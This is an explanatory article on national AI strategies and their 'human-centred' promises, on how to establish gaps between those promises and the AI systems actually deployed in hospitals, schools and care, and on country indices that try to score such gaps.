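# National AI strategies and human-centred values: the gap between policy and practice

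## What national AI strategies promise

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to meet them. A typical strategy covers research funding, skills, data, computing power and the use of AI in public services. Most strategies also promise that AI will respect people's rights, dignity, autonomy and welfare, and that humans will stay in control of it. Governments call this approach "human-centred" or "human-centric", and the values behind it "human-centred values". The promise matters most where the state uses AI on people who cannot easily go elsewhere, such as hospital patients, school pupils and care home residents.

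### What a strategy is, and whom it binds

National AI strategies are recent. South Korea released a master plan for an "intelligent information society" in 2016, and Japan followed with its AI Technology Strategy in March 2017. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations* (Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma 2022), whose sample closed in May 2020, found no strategies from Africa, Oceania or South America. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024. Newcomers include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. These data cover what governments have published, which the report describes as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

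Different kinds of bodies write national AI strategies in different countries. A group of experts under the mathematician Cédric Villani wrote the report behind France's strategy. In the United States, the president issued an executive order in 2019 and a White House committee set out the research priorities. In Japan, according to a timeline from CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, one council produced the 2017 strategy and another the 2019 one, while the Cabinet Office and the communications ministry wrote principles alongside them. The division of labour affects what a strategy leaves out. Estonia's expert group included an overview of ethics in its report, but Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma point out that the 2019–2021 strategy, led by the economics ministry, did not mention it. The experts had also left social impact to the ministries for social affairs and for education, which were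 working on it separately.

Ministers use a national AI strategy to announce the laws, guidelines and spending they have in mind, each of which then needs a further decision by somebody else. Unlike a law, which a court or regulator can enforce against a hospital, a school or a company, a strategy is not binding. It also differs from a guideline, which gives advice on good conduct that developers or public bodies may follow or ignore, and from a budget, which permits a stated sum to be spent in a stated period. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma argue that strategies still influence research funding, the drafting of law and public procurement, through which public bodies specify, buy, accept and manage products and services. But they think it very likely that many of the strategies they read will have less concrete influence than the writers hoped.

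The commitments within a strategy differ just as much in how firm they are. *Japan's AI Strategy and Society Principles of Human-Centric AI*, a set of slides published by the Council of Europe in 2020, lists dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability as principles. It also includes an education target for 2025 covering all high-school graduates, about a million people. An auditor can check the education target by counting graduates but has no agreed unit for measuring dignity.

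### Five sources of "human-centred"

The phrase is older than the best-known texts that use it. In 2016, South Korea's planners chose a "human-centered" society as their vision without defining the term. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma conclude that it essentially meant preparing Koreans for the social and economic changes that AI would bring. Four sets of principles followed between March and November 2019, and a fifth in 2021.

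Japan published first, in March 2019, when its Cabinet Office issued the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. The document treats AI very broadly, as "highly complex information systems in general". Under its human-centric principle, AI must not infringe the rights in Japan's constitution and in international standards. It should expand people's abilities and let them pursue their own well-being, without making them over-dependent on it. People "must judge and decide for themselves" how to use it. Those who deploy it should also consider its "user-friendliness", so that people with little information or technology can benefit too. Documents of this type rarely treat usability as a matter of ethics. The Cabinet Office addressed these principles mainly to legislators and public administrators, and set out separate principles for developers and operators.

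European guidance emphasised control. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group, list seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight". They describe three forms of oversight: a person can approve each decision (human-in-the-loop), watch the system and step in when needed (human-on-the-loop), or decide whether and when to use the system (human-in-command). A self-assessment checklist followed in July 2020. The Commission's own 2019 communication on human-centric AI put welfare first, describing AI as a tool for serving people and improving their lives. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma argue that the Commission's later white paper narrowed human-centricity to compliance with basic rights. They regard such compliance as a minimum, and warn that otherwise the concept becomes "a term in political rhetoric". A recital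 in the later AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, restates the seven requirements but describes them as "non-binding", unlike the Act's own rules.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, spread the phrase most widely in diplomacy. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted that May, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. In the recommendation, the phrase refers mainly to rights. Everyone who builds or operates AI should respect "democratic and human-centred values", which include non-discrimination, dignity, autonomy, privacy, social justice and labour rights, and should put safeguards in place, such as a capacity for "human agency and oversight". When governments revised the text in May 2024, they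 changed the principle's heading from "Human-centred values and fairness" to one that names the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The older phrase now appears only in the text beneath, though the OECD's catalogue entry on Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* still shows the old heading. The revision also responded to safety concerns by calling for people to be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment rather than a legally binding one, with an expectation that governments "will do their best".

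Australia lists "human-centred values" by name, as the second of eight voluntary principles in the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). Under this principle, AI systems should respect "human rights, diversity, and the autonomy of individuals". The explanation underneath reads, "Machines should serve humans, and not the other way around." It also permits interference with certain rights where this is reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Well-being has its own principle, and human oversight comes under accountability. In October 2025 the government published simpler guidance for industry, with six practices, which it presents as an evolution of the principles. Its web page now describes the eight principles in the past tense.

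UNESCO (2021), the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, based its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on the "inviolable and inherent dignity of every human", from which the rights follow. Member states apply the text "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO addressed them both as regulators of AI and as "AI actors" themselves, so the recommendation applies directly to a government that buys software for its schools or clinics. Its policy areas include education as well as health and social well-being.

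These meanings overlap, but a system can satisfy one and fail another. A motion sensor in a care home may serve residents' welfare by preventing falls but take away privacy they value. A marking tool may treat all groups of pupils alike but give the teacher no way to overrule it. A diagnostic system may respect every right on the OECD's list but be so awkward that nurses stop using it. UNESCO acknowledged that values can conflict and left the balance to be assessed case by case. A government that promises human-centred AI without saying which of these meanings it intends has wide discretion over how to fulfil that promise.

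### What close readings of the strategies found

Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma studied how much the promises about people count in the actual measures of twelve AI strategies: those of the EU, Finland, India, France, South Korea, Germany, Lithuania, Estonia, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and the United States. They examined what role each strategy gave to people and what its writers proposed to do about it. They then marked whether it dealt with eight human dimensions, including public engagement, effects on human rights, changes to work, user experience and universal design, which means making a product usable by people of differing abilities. The EU and France dealt with all eight, Finland with six, and Lithuania, Estonia and China with three each. Nearly all the strategies described a desirable society and planned for changes in jobs and schooling, but most did not address usability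 and user experience. The researchers concluded that the general tendency was "technology-driven".

The researchers' examples are more informative than their scores, and several come from education and care. India's strategy has the slogan "AI for all", yet its writers blamed the low uptake of educational technology mainly on the "unwillingness of teachers and students" to adopt it, without asking why they were unwilling. The road maps in Japan's 2017 strategy rest "solely on possibilities in terms of technology", and its picture of the future includes general-purpose robots as family members, "solving the problem of nursing care". German planners left ethics and working life to the implementation phase, after engineers had finished the design. The researchers did not give China the mark for public engagement because its planners understood it as guiding public opinion towards acceptance.

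The standard used to judge the strategies deserves some caution, because both researchers study how people interact with technology, a field that values usability highly, while a strategy exists partly to list what an industry needs to grow. They concede this themselves, and dropped their working title, *The Forgotten Human*, because it was unfair to most of the drafting groups. The sample is also old, and they note that Japan had already found a new way of shaping its strategy by 2019.

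Wright (2021), in *Public Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a second study, by Gianluigi Viscusi, Anca Rusu and Marie-Valentine Florin, of the values that drive public AI strategies. Governments referred to transparency, privacy and responsibility more often than to human dignity, and preferred words such as efficiency to words such as democracy. They also identified fewer risks than values, which led Wright to wonder what problem the values were supposed to solve. Word counts can mislead, since a strict privacy rule protects dignity even if nobody uses the word. Still, administrators can act on most of the favoured terms without the debate needed to decide what dignity requires.

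Saheb (2024), in *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*, found a more favourable picture in a different sample, made up of 57 policy documents on ethical AI from 24 countries. Text-mining software identified 19 topics, which Saheb grouped into six themes. Autonomy, accountability and democratic values all feature, and Saheb reports a shared position that AI should remain under human supervision and not become fully autonomous. But because Saheb chose documents about ethics, the results cannot show how much weight general strategies give these values compared with growth and skills. Even in this sample, the norms rested on "generic and abstract concepts".

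### What newer strategies put first

The order of priorities has changed since 2019. Stanford HAI identifies sovereignty as an emerging central principle of national AI policy, meaning a state's capacity to decide for itself how it develops, uses and governs AI. Much of the visible effort goes into hardware. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

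In January 2025 the US president rescinded earlier AI directives in an order on "removing barriers" to US leadership. In July the White House released America's AI Action Plan, which covers innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and China's premier announced a 13-point plan for global coordination and technical standards. In October the European Commission presented its Apply AI Strategy, which aims to speed up the use of AI in key industries.

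None of this means that governments have withdrawn their older promises. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, although the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The first measures of the EU's AI Act took effect the same month. Headline aims are also a poor guide to the rest of a strategy document. But a government that wants faster adoption will have more AI systems in use with patients and pupils, and so more occasions to keep or break its promises.

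### From strategy to daily use

At least six decisions, usually made by different people, separate a minister's promise from what a nurse sees on a screen. The table traces one common promise, that humans stay in control, through these decisions. The details vary by country.

| Link | Who usually decides | What "humans stay in control" turns into |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The cabinet or a lead ministry | A statement of principle |
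| Guidance | A regulator, digital agency or sector ministry | Advice on what a human reviewer should be able to do |
| Budget | The finance ministry and parliament, then regions or municipalities | Money for training and staff time, or no money |
| Purchase | A region, municipality, hospital or school | Contract terms on explanations, records and the power to overrule |
| Installed system | The vendor, with the buyer's technical staff | A screen layout, default settings and an override button |
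| Daily use | A doctor, teacher or care worker | A choice to accept or question one particular output |

In Australia, the first steps from principle to practice are easy to trace. The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* names five mechanisms through which governments should apply the ethics principles: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. More detailed impact-assessment guidance, under the heading *Human-centred values*, gives officials specific cases to watch for. In one, algorithms that selected patients for extra care referred black patients less often than white patients in the same state of health. In another, a cancer-detection system was biased towards lighter skin because its developers had not collected diverse enough images. Officials who have read these cases know what to ask a vendor, but the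 hospital that signs the contract may not ask those questions.

A public body has the most leverage over a vendor when it is buying, because the vendor wants the sale. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma note that public buyers can create demand for the qualities they care about, but that administrations do not recognise this well enough. Spending is growing. By Stanford HAI's count, the United Kingdom committed about $1.6 billion to public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, 28% of it in 2024 alone.

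The ministry that made the promise often controls neither the organisation that buys the AI system nor the people who use it. In Sweden, for example, regions run the hospitals, and municipalities run most schools and much of the care for older people. A commitment can therefore fail at any stage without anyone deciding to break it. The system may never arrive, or a safeguard may be written down but never applied. Front-line staff can also bypass the process entirely through shadow use, which means using systems their organisation never approved. When a teacher opens an unapproved chatbot, for example, no official has assessed, funded or bought it.

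## What counts as a gap between policy and practice

A policy–practice gap is the difference between what a government committed itself to and what its deployed systems do. "Deployed" means in routine use on real patients, pupils or people receiving care, so pilots and plans do not count. Critics often allege a gap by setting a fine phrase from a strategy beside a news story about a faulty algorithm, which skips most of the reasoning. Written out in full, the claim has four premises:

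1. A government committed itself to a value, V.
2. V requires a safeguard or an outcome, R, that an outsider could observe.
3. An organisation uses an AI system, S, under that government's authority.
4. S lacks R.

There is a gap if all four are true. If any is false, the system may still be harmful, wasteful or illegal, but nobody has shown that the government failed to do what it promised.

Suppose a health ministry promises in its AI strategy that AI in hospitals will treat patients fairly and leave decisions to clinicians. A hospital then buys a triage tool that uses the symptoms and vital signs of each person who arrives in the emergency department to flag those who seem to need urgent care. A nurse sees the result and decides the patient's place in the queue.

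### Testing the premises

How serious a gap is depends on how firmly the government committed itself. Neglecting an aspiration, such as respect for patients' dignity, is much less serious than breaking a promise that an inspector can check, such as "Every hospital will test its triage tool for bias before first use", or ignoring a statutory duty. Principles from a university, a professional body or a panel of experts do not commit the government to anything until ministers adopt them.

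Premise 2 causes the most trouble, because people who agree on a value can disagree about what it requires. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several conflicting meanings, all of which people can hold rationally and sincerely. The conflict appears only when somebody turns the word into a practical requirement.

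Whether the triage tool is fair can depend on how fairness is measured. For example, two groups of 1,000 patients might come to the hospital, with 200 people in group A and 100 in group B needing urgent care. The tool flags 250 people in group A, of whom 150 are urgent, and 125 in group B, of whom 75 are. It is fair by two measures, since in each group it finds 75% of the urgent cases and 60% of its flags are correct. But it also wrongly flags 100 of the 800 non-urgent patients in group A (12.5%) and 50 of the 900 in group B (5.6%), so it wrongly prioritises non-urgent patients in group A more than twice as often. As long as the groups differ in how often they need urgent care, and the tool raises both correct and false alarms, no adjustment can make all three figures equal across the groups. A ministry that promised "fairness" without choosing a measure has therefore left R open. A researcher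 can use whichever measure the government adopted in later guidance or, if there is none, try several, in which case the evidence of a gap is strongest when the tool fails them all.

Whether something counts as a gap also depends on who is responsible for the system. Private companies develop most AI, as Mittelstadt notes, including much of what public bodies use. The ministry's authority is clear where it pays for the tool, licenses the hospital or can set conditions on use, even if a region owns the hospital or a company runs it. Its authority is doubtful where a private clinic buys the tool with patients' fees. A careful finding also names the level that failed. If the ministry could have required a bias audit (a test of whether errors or outcomes differ between groups) but never did, a hospital without one has broken no rule, and the ministry is responsible for the gap.

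Evidence for premise 4 has to come from the system itself, and it is scarce. *Responsible implementation of AI in government* (Peters, 2026) reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies. Ten covered full-scale deployment, and ten reported an outcome, which was partial success in nine cases and failure in one. If an outsider finds no bias audit on the hospital's website, someone may still have carried one out, so the right entry is "unknown". If the government also promised to publish its audits, the failure to publish one is itself a gap, but it concerns transparency and does not show whether the system is fair.

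### Four forms of gap, and the reverse case

Non-deployment is a gap in which the promised system never reaches routine use. Suppose the ministry announced that the triage tool would be working in all 40 of the country's emergency departments within three years. Three years later, two hospitals have run pilots and none uses the tool daily. Premises 3 and 4 don't apply because there is no system in routine use to examine. Because the ministry promised the system itself, the argument needs a small change, with R now standing for the system's presence. Non-deployment is not always bad, because a hospital that tests the tool, finds it unsafe and rejects it has kept the promise to protect patients at the expense of the promise to deliver the tool.

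A missing safeguard is easier to identify. The hospital uses the tool every day, but nobody has carried out the bias audit that the ministry promised. This can usually be checked by looking for the audit report. Even if the tool is fair, the ministry has not kept its promise until somebody does the audit.

Symbolic compliance means that a safeguard exists on paper but does not affect decisions. For example, the hospital might require a nurse to confirm each result, and its logs might record nurses confirming 99% of them within two seconds. That figure alone is weak evidence of symbolic compliance, because nurses would also accept nearly every result from an excellent tool. A better test is to count how many errors the nurses catch, either among results that later proved wrong or among known errors slipped into a training exercise. If they catch none, or catch them but lack the authority to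 change the queue, the hospital does not have human oversight, which requires that a person can actually understand, question and overrule the system.

The hardest form to prove is the contrary outcome, in which the safeguards operate and people still receive treatment that the stated value rules out. Suppose the hospital's auditors compare men with women and old with young, and find no difference, and nurses overrule doubtful results. But patients who speak the local language poorly describe their symptoms in fewer words, so the tool flags them less often and they wait longer than equally ill patients who speak it well. The auditors miss this because they didn't compare patients by language. To detect it, a researcher needs a measure of how ill the patients were that is independent of the tool, such as doctors' later findings. One tool can show several forms of gap in turn, since the hospital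 that finally runs the missing audit may discover a contrary outcome.

Practice can also come before policy. The hospital's own doctors might test the tool for language bias and publish the results years before any ministry asks them to, which gives patients more protection than the government promised. A hospital might also start using the tool while the ministry is still drafting its strategy. Premise 1 is then false because the government has made no commitment, so there is no gap between policy and practice, even if the tool performs badly and harms patients.

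### Failure, discretion, decoupling and deceit

Social scientists were studying how daily work differs from official plans long before governments wrote AI strategies. Their concepts help explain gaps between policy and practice, but none of them means the same thing as "gap".

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973) follows a US federal project meant to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. The plan was to build a hangar and a terminal, and to lease the terminal to a company that would hire minority workers. The money was available, local people seemed well disposed and there was little conflict, yet almost nothing had happened after several years (O'Toole, 2011, *The EDA in Oakland*). Pressman and Wildavsky traced the failure to "the complexity of joint action", because too many participants had to give too many approvals and then stick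 to them.

If six decisions separate a minister's promise from the software a nurse uses, and each has an independent 90% chance of preserving the promise, the chance that all six preserve it is only 53% (0.9⁶). Critics consider this calculation too pessimistic, because officials can persist, bundle approvals together or build momentum. If officials get a second try at each step when the first fails, with the same odds, the chance per step rises to 99% and the chance for all six to 94%.

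Ordinary implementation failure can produce a gap that nobody wanted, most obviously when a system is never deployed. But a triage tool that arrives three years late and far over budget still respects the ministry's values if every safeguard is in place. A gap can also exist when implementation succeeds, as when the tool arrives on time and works exactly as specified, but the specification left out the bias audit.

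The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and social workers have more to do than their time allows. They ration and simplify, and their routines become the policy that the public actually meets. A nurse with thirty people in the waiting room who confirms every result from an AI tool without reading it is using this kind of discretion. So is a nurse who overrules the tool, and the promise of human control depends on nurses doing so. A gap between policy and practice therefore exists when staff depart from the safeguard of human control, not whenever they depart from the tool's advice.

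Some organisations routinely keep policy separate from their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations set up offices, programmes and procedures partly because society regards them as proper and modern. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Because they often conflict with efficiency, organisations "decouple" them from daily activity and replace inspection with "a logic of confidence and good faith". For example, a hospital might appoint an AI ethics board because every reputable hospital has one, but never ask the board to review its triage tool.

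Decoupling is one explanation of symbolic compliance, but a safeguard can also fail because of a badly designed screen or exhausted staff. Peters applies Meyer and Rowan's theory to AI in government and concludes that standards, ethics boards and audits are largely symbolic there. This conclusion rests partly on omissions in the reviewed studies. Eight of the 24 mention no concrete mechanism, but mechanisms may exist that the researchers did not describe.

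Decoupling can happen without anyone being insincere, whereas ethics washing implies intent. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) compares ethics washing to "greenwashing" and describes it as a way for companies to avoid regulation by appearing ethical without being so. Munn's example is the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles. The council had no power to stop any project, which shows that it was weak but not why Google made it so. Proving ethics washing would require evidence of motive, such as internal memos or lobbying records. The accusation also changes when it concerns a government, because the government would itself write the regulation. A ministry might publish principles to delay a law that companies dislike. The four-premise argument does not depend on motive, so a researcher can establish a gap without determining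 whether anyone was sincere.

### Can anyone break a vague principle?

Some critics believe that AI principles are too vague to guide anybody, which would also make them too vague to break. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives that had published such principles, and observed that they had converged on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice). He thinks the resemblance is misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

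- a common aim, the patient's health, and a formal duty to put the patient's interests first;
- a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to specific rules;
- tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing;
- courts and professional boards that can punish negligence.

Without these, he argues, developers interpret "fair" as they see fit, and agreement on the word conceals disagreement about what to do.

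Munn goes further and calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are isolated because engineers work and train in settings that largely ignore ethics, and toothless because violating them has no consequences. He cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which software developers and students told to consider a professional code of ethics made much the same decisions as a control group. He also cites interviews at five companies by Vakkuri and colleagues, in which every participant called ethics important but none said that their development work took it into account. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that a code has no discernible effect merely by existing, but does have one when an organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists now regard a focus on high-level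 principles as insufficient at best.

Some defenders of guidelines reply that Munn chose weak examples, and that some guidelines already break their principles down into more than 70 specific requirements. A requirement does not need to prescribe a technical solution, as long as a non-expert can tell whether somebody has met it. Where values conflict, a guideline can oblige the developer to choose between them, act on the choice and publish it. On this view, the lack of penalties is an enforcement problem that law or certification can fix, not a reason to discard the guideline. Others think principles work mainly by changing a profession's habits of mind. In medicine, for example, the principle of patient autonomy helped replace the maxim "doctor knows best" with informed consent.

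Munn calls the principles meaningless, but he also concludes that there is a gap between high-minded principles and technological practice. These claims are hard to reconcile, because no practice could fall short of principles that meant nothing. More plausibly, the words in these principles apply clearly in some cases and are disputed in others. People may disagree about whether a robot that washes a care home resident offends her dignity, but few would say that a hospital respects a patient's dignity if it leaves her on a trolley overnight because of a software fault.

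Much of the critics' evidence also concerns companies and their engineers. Mittelstadt allows that, for public-sector software, a commitment to public service may be implicit in the institutions. His contrast weakens further in a hospital, where the nurses and doctors who use the triage tool belong to the professions he holds up as a model, although the vendor's engineers do not.

Organisations can also settle what a principle requires before anyone argues about whether a system meets it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes internal audits in which a developer treats failure to meet its declared principles as a risk and checks for it before release. Munn recommends this framework as an alternative to ethical principles, although its auditors would be testing systems against such principles. For military AI, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas,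 2024) proposes that an independent ethics board, with members from several interested groups, interpret the prescribed principles and turn them into criteria for development and use. The objection that principles are vague is therefore a serious one against claims that rely on a strategy's general wording alone, but it has little force where a ministry has itself written down the safeguard.

### Lag or breach

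A minister could accept all this and still argue that it is too soon to expect the promise to be kept. Strategies set long-term aims, and hospitals cannot retrain their staff in a month. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early attempt to model how policies take effect, holds that implementation starts only after a government has set its goals, passed the legislation and committed the funds. By that standard, critics who fault a ministry six months after it launched its strategy may be judging it before implementation has begun.

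"Not yet" is a better defence for some commitments than for others. A promise to put a triage tool in every emergency department is an aim, and a ministry that is behind schedule can reasonably answer "not yet". A promise that clinicians will stay in control is a condition on any tool in use, so it applies from the first day a nurse relies on one. If that safeguard is missing, "not yet" is a poor answer unless the strategy openly announced a transition period, because oversight that arrives in four years does not help patients who are already in the queue.

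Several kinds of evidence help to tell a lag from a breach. The table applies them to the triage tool.

| Evidence | Suggests a lag | Suggests a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The date is still ahead, or the ministry moved it openly and gave reasons | The date passed without explanation, or the target vanished from later documents |
| Money and staff | Parliament has funded the audits and hospitals are hiring auditors | The audits have no budget and nobody has the job |
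| Order of events | The hospital holds the tool back until the audit is complete | The hospital switches the tool on and leaves the audit for later |
| Trend | More hospitals complete audits each year | More hospitals use the tool each year, and none completes an audit |
| Response to a warning | The ministry suspends or repairs the tool | The ministry learns that the audit is missing and lets use continue |

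The order of events and the response to a warning deserve the most weight, because they show what officials did when they had a choice. Deadlines are less reliable, because a cautious ministry can avoid missing them by leaving dates out of its promises. A researcher can partly correct for this by comparing how quickly the ministry keeps different promises in the same strategy. If it paid for the triage tool within a year and has still not paid for the audits after four, the delay reflects its priorities.

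### An early attempt to measure the gap

*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) was an early attempt to compare principles with their implementation across countries. Tidjon and Khomh inspected more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100, published between 2016 and 2022, which yielded 100 statements of principles from 29 countries. They searched these statements for keywords such as "fair" and "transparen", and transparency came up most often. They then collected 121 "implementations" from 14 countries: 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 20 laws, 16 tools for assessing algorithms, 10 training courses, 8 standards, 7 governance documents and 6 checklists.

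The researchers compared the two collections and identified five gaps. Developers had built many tools for fairness but none for principles such as accountability, contestability and autonomy. Few standards gave step-by-step instructions. Courses explained what AI ethics is but seldom taught how to apply it. Companies had barely incorporated the principles into their corporate governance. The materials also did not cover artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. The researchers attributed these gaps to the narrow technical outlook of the people who build the tools, a lack of diversity among them, the complexity of machine learning, the influence of industry funding, and a lack of metrics for ethical principles.

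Their study is a useful inventory of what a conscientious developer could draw on in 2022, but it fails at several premises as a test of whether governments keep their word. Many of the principles did not come from governments. The sample entry for Canada is a declaration by the University of Montréal, and South Africa's principles come from a research institute. The list of implementations includes the US Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed decades before anyone wrote the principles it supposedly implements, and the European expert group's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which is itself a statement of principles. The national scores quoted in the study measure readiness for AI, not conduct. Most importantly, the study did not examine any deployed systems, so it does not test premises 3 and 4, and a country could have every item on the list while still running a triage tool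 that no one has audited.

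## Country indices that compare policy with practice

Country indices are meant to score how well countries keep their promises with a single number, which Tidjon and Khomh did not do in their collection of principles and tools. A ministry can quote a good rank in a press release, and a campaign group can use a poor one to press for a law. Most AI indices measure either technical strength or the quality of policy. The AI-Family Integration Index (2025) and the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) are also designed to measure what governments do to carry out their policies.

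### How evidence becomes a score

An index starts from a broad idea, such as "responsible AI", that nobody can observe directly. Its designers split the idea into dimensions, and each dimension into indicators that researchers can check, such as whether a country has a law on automated decisions. Researchers collect evidence for each indicator, grade it against a written scale, then weight the grades and combine them into one figure. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), for example, compares 40 countries on 43 indicators, using policy documents, governance practices, research output and exposure to risk.

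The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides AI indices into two groups. Those on development and adoption mostly combine quantitative indicators, while those on governance, ethics and democratic values depend more on judgement, because someone has to decide how well a law or strategy protects rights.

Averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In the AI-Family Integration Index, the United States scores 10 out of 10 for its history of adoption and industry leadership but 6 for adapting AI to different regions and groups. A gain on the first measure would cancel an equal loss on the second. A country could therefore raise its score by funding laboratories even if its hospitals kept using unaudited tools.

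A score also has to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if another team would reach the same number from the same evidence, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Two researchers can agree on how often a strategy mentions dignity, but their count does not measure how nurses treat patients.

### The AI-Family Integration Index

*AI-Family Integration Index (AFII)* (Mahajan, 2025) assesses how ready 13 countries are to bring AI into family life, care, education and therapy. It covers the ten countries that led a 2024 Stanford ranking of AI strength, plus Brazil, South Africa and Sweden. Each country receives two scores out of ten. The policy score reflects how far its strategies and other official documents deal with ten themes, including AI caregiving, robot ethics and "AI kinship", the idea that a machine can become a kind of relative.

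The practice score, which Mahajan calls "real-time", is the plain average of ten dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10:

- technological infrastructure
- cultural and philosophical receptivity
- legal, ethical and consent frameworks
- local adaptability and inclusivity
- AI talent, young people's exposure to AI and emotional literacy
- public narratives and symbolic trust
- historical adoption and industry leadership
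- family structure and the sharing of emotional labour
- affordability and equal access
- the safety of systems that simulate emotion

France, for instance, has eight scores of 8, a 7 for talent and emotional literacy, and a 6 for cultural receptivity. These add up to 77, which gives a practice score of 7.7. The last column of the table shows the practice score minus the policy score.

| Country | Policy | Practice | Difference |
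|---|---|---|---|
| France | 9.5 | 7.7 | −1.8 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 8.3 | −1.2 |
| Japan | 9.6 | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| United States | 7.9 | 7.4 | −0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 8.7 | 8.4 | −0.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.8 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| Singapore | 9.7 | 9.6 | −0.1 |
| India | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Brazil | 5.1 | 5.2 | +0.1 |
| South Korea | 8.5 | 8.8 | +0.3 |
| South Africa | 3.6 | 4.8 | +1.2 |
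| China | 4.1 | 7.6 | +3.5 |

Mahajan presents the gap between ethical intent and deployment as a key finding. Seven of the 13 countries do score lower on practice than on policy, while four score higher and two score the same. But the differences add up to only +0.1, a mean of about +0.01. China and South Africa account for 4.7 of the 5.1 points of positive difference, and without them the mean falls to −0.4. A reader could therefore use the same table to report either that most countries fall short of their policies or that countries on average live up to them.

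The mean is misleading because a positive difference does not show that a government kept its promises. China's policy score is low because its documents contain little on these themes, and Mahajan describes its deployment of emotional and relational AI as running ahead of ethical governance. Averaging China's +3.5 with France's −1.8 uses the score of a government that promised little to offset the shortfall of one that promised a lot.

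Even within one country, subtracting one score from the other is doubtful, because the ten policy themes and the ten practice dimensions are different lists. Trust and cultural acceptance appear on both in some form, but AI kinship has no direct counterpart among the practice dimensions, and broadband has none among the policy themes. France's 1.8-point difference therefore does not measure how much of its policy has yet to be carried out.

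### What the practice score contains

All the evidence comes from English-language secondary sources, mostly from 2015 to 2025: academic papers, policy documents, other indices, reports by campaign groups and media coverage. Two researchers coded the texts independently and, after discussion, agreed in more than 85% of cases, which is some evidence of reliability. But the practice score includes no direct observation of deployed systems, such as inspecting a care home's software, reading a hospital's logs or testing a system for bias.

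Much of Mahajan's measure of practice covers policy again. One dimension is legal, ethical and consent frameworks. Germany gets a 9 there for binding rules in line with EU law, and France gets an 8, partly because of EU data-protection law and the then "upcoming" AI Act. France also gets an 8 for historical adoption and industry leadership, partly because of the Villani report, so the document behind its national AI strategy counts as evidence that France acts on that strategy.

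Societies score highest on the cultural dimension if they accept relationships between people and AI in public discussion, rituals and stories. Mahajan gives France and Germany only a 6 each, finding that relational AI is not yet widely normal in France and that Germany's rationalist ethics leave little room for it. But people who reject such relationships may be exercising the autonomy that their government promised to respect. Without this dimension, Germany's practice score rises to 8.6 and France's to 7.9, which reduces their shortfalls to about 0.9 and 1.6.

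The ranking is also sensitive to how the dimensions are weighted. Mahajan weights all ten equally, on the grounds that experts have not agreed on their relative importance. On only the three dimensions closest to human-centred values (legal and consent frameworks, inclusivity, and emotional safety), Sweden moves from fourth place to second with a score of 9.0, while Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom tie at 8.7. In the full index, only half a point separates second place from sixth.

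Some labels contradict the index's own cut-offs, under which a score above 8 is high, 6 to 8 is moderate and anything lower is low. Germany scores 8.3 for practice, which is high, but in the discussion Mahajan groups it with France as "Delayed Implementers" whose practice is only moderate. China scores 7.6 for practice, which is moderate, but Mahajan presents it as the one example of low policy and high practice. Under the cut-offs, France is the only delayed implementer and no country combines low policy with high practice.

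Mahajan acknowledges several of the weaknesses, including poorer data on non-English-speaking and lower-income countries, reliance on secondary sources and possible bias in interpretation. Mahajan suggests using expert panels to set the weights and ethnographic studies to check the results. For now, the high scores of Singapore and Japan are hypotheses about care technology that need to be tested against direct evidence from the places where people use it.

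### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, took a more promising approach to its index. Its researchers turned international commitments, including UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD principles, into indicators. They then hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. Many of the governments had endorsed those texts, so the index mostly measures them against standards they had accepted. The second edition came out on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria.

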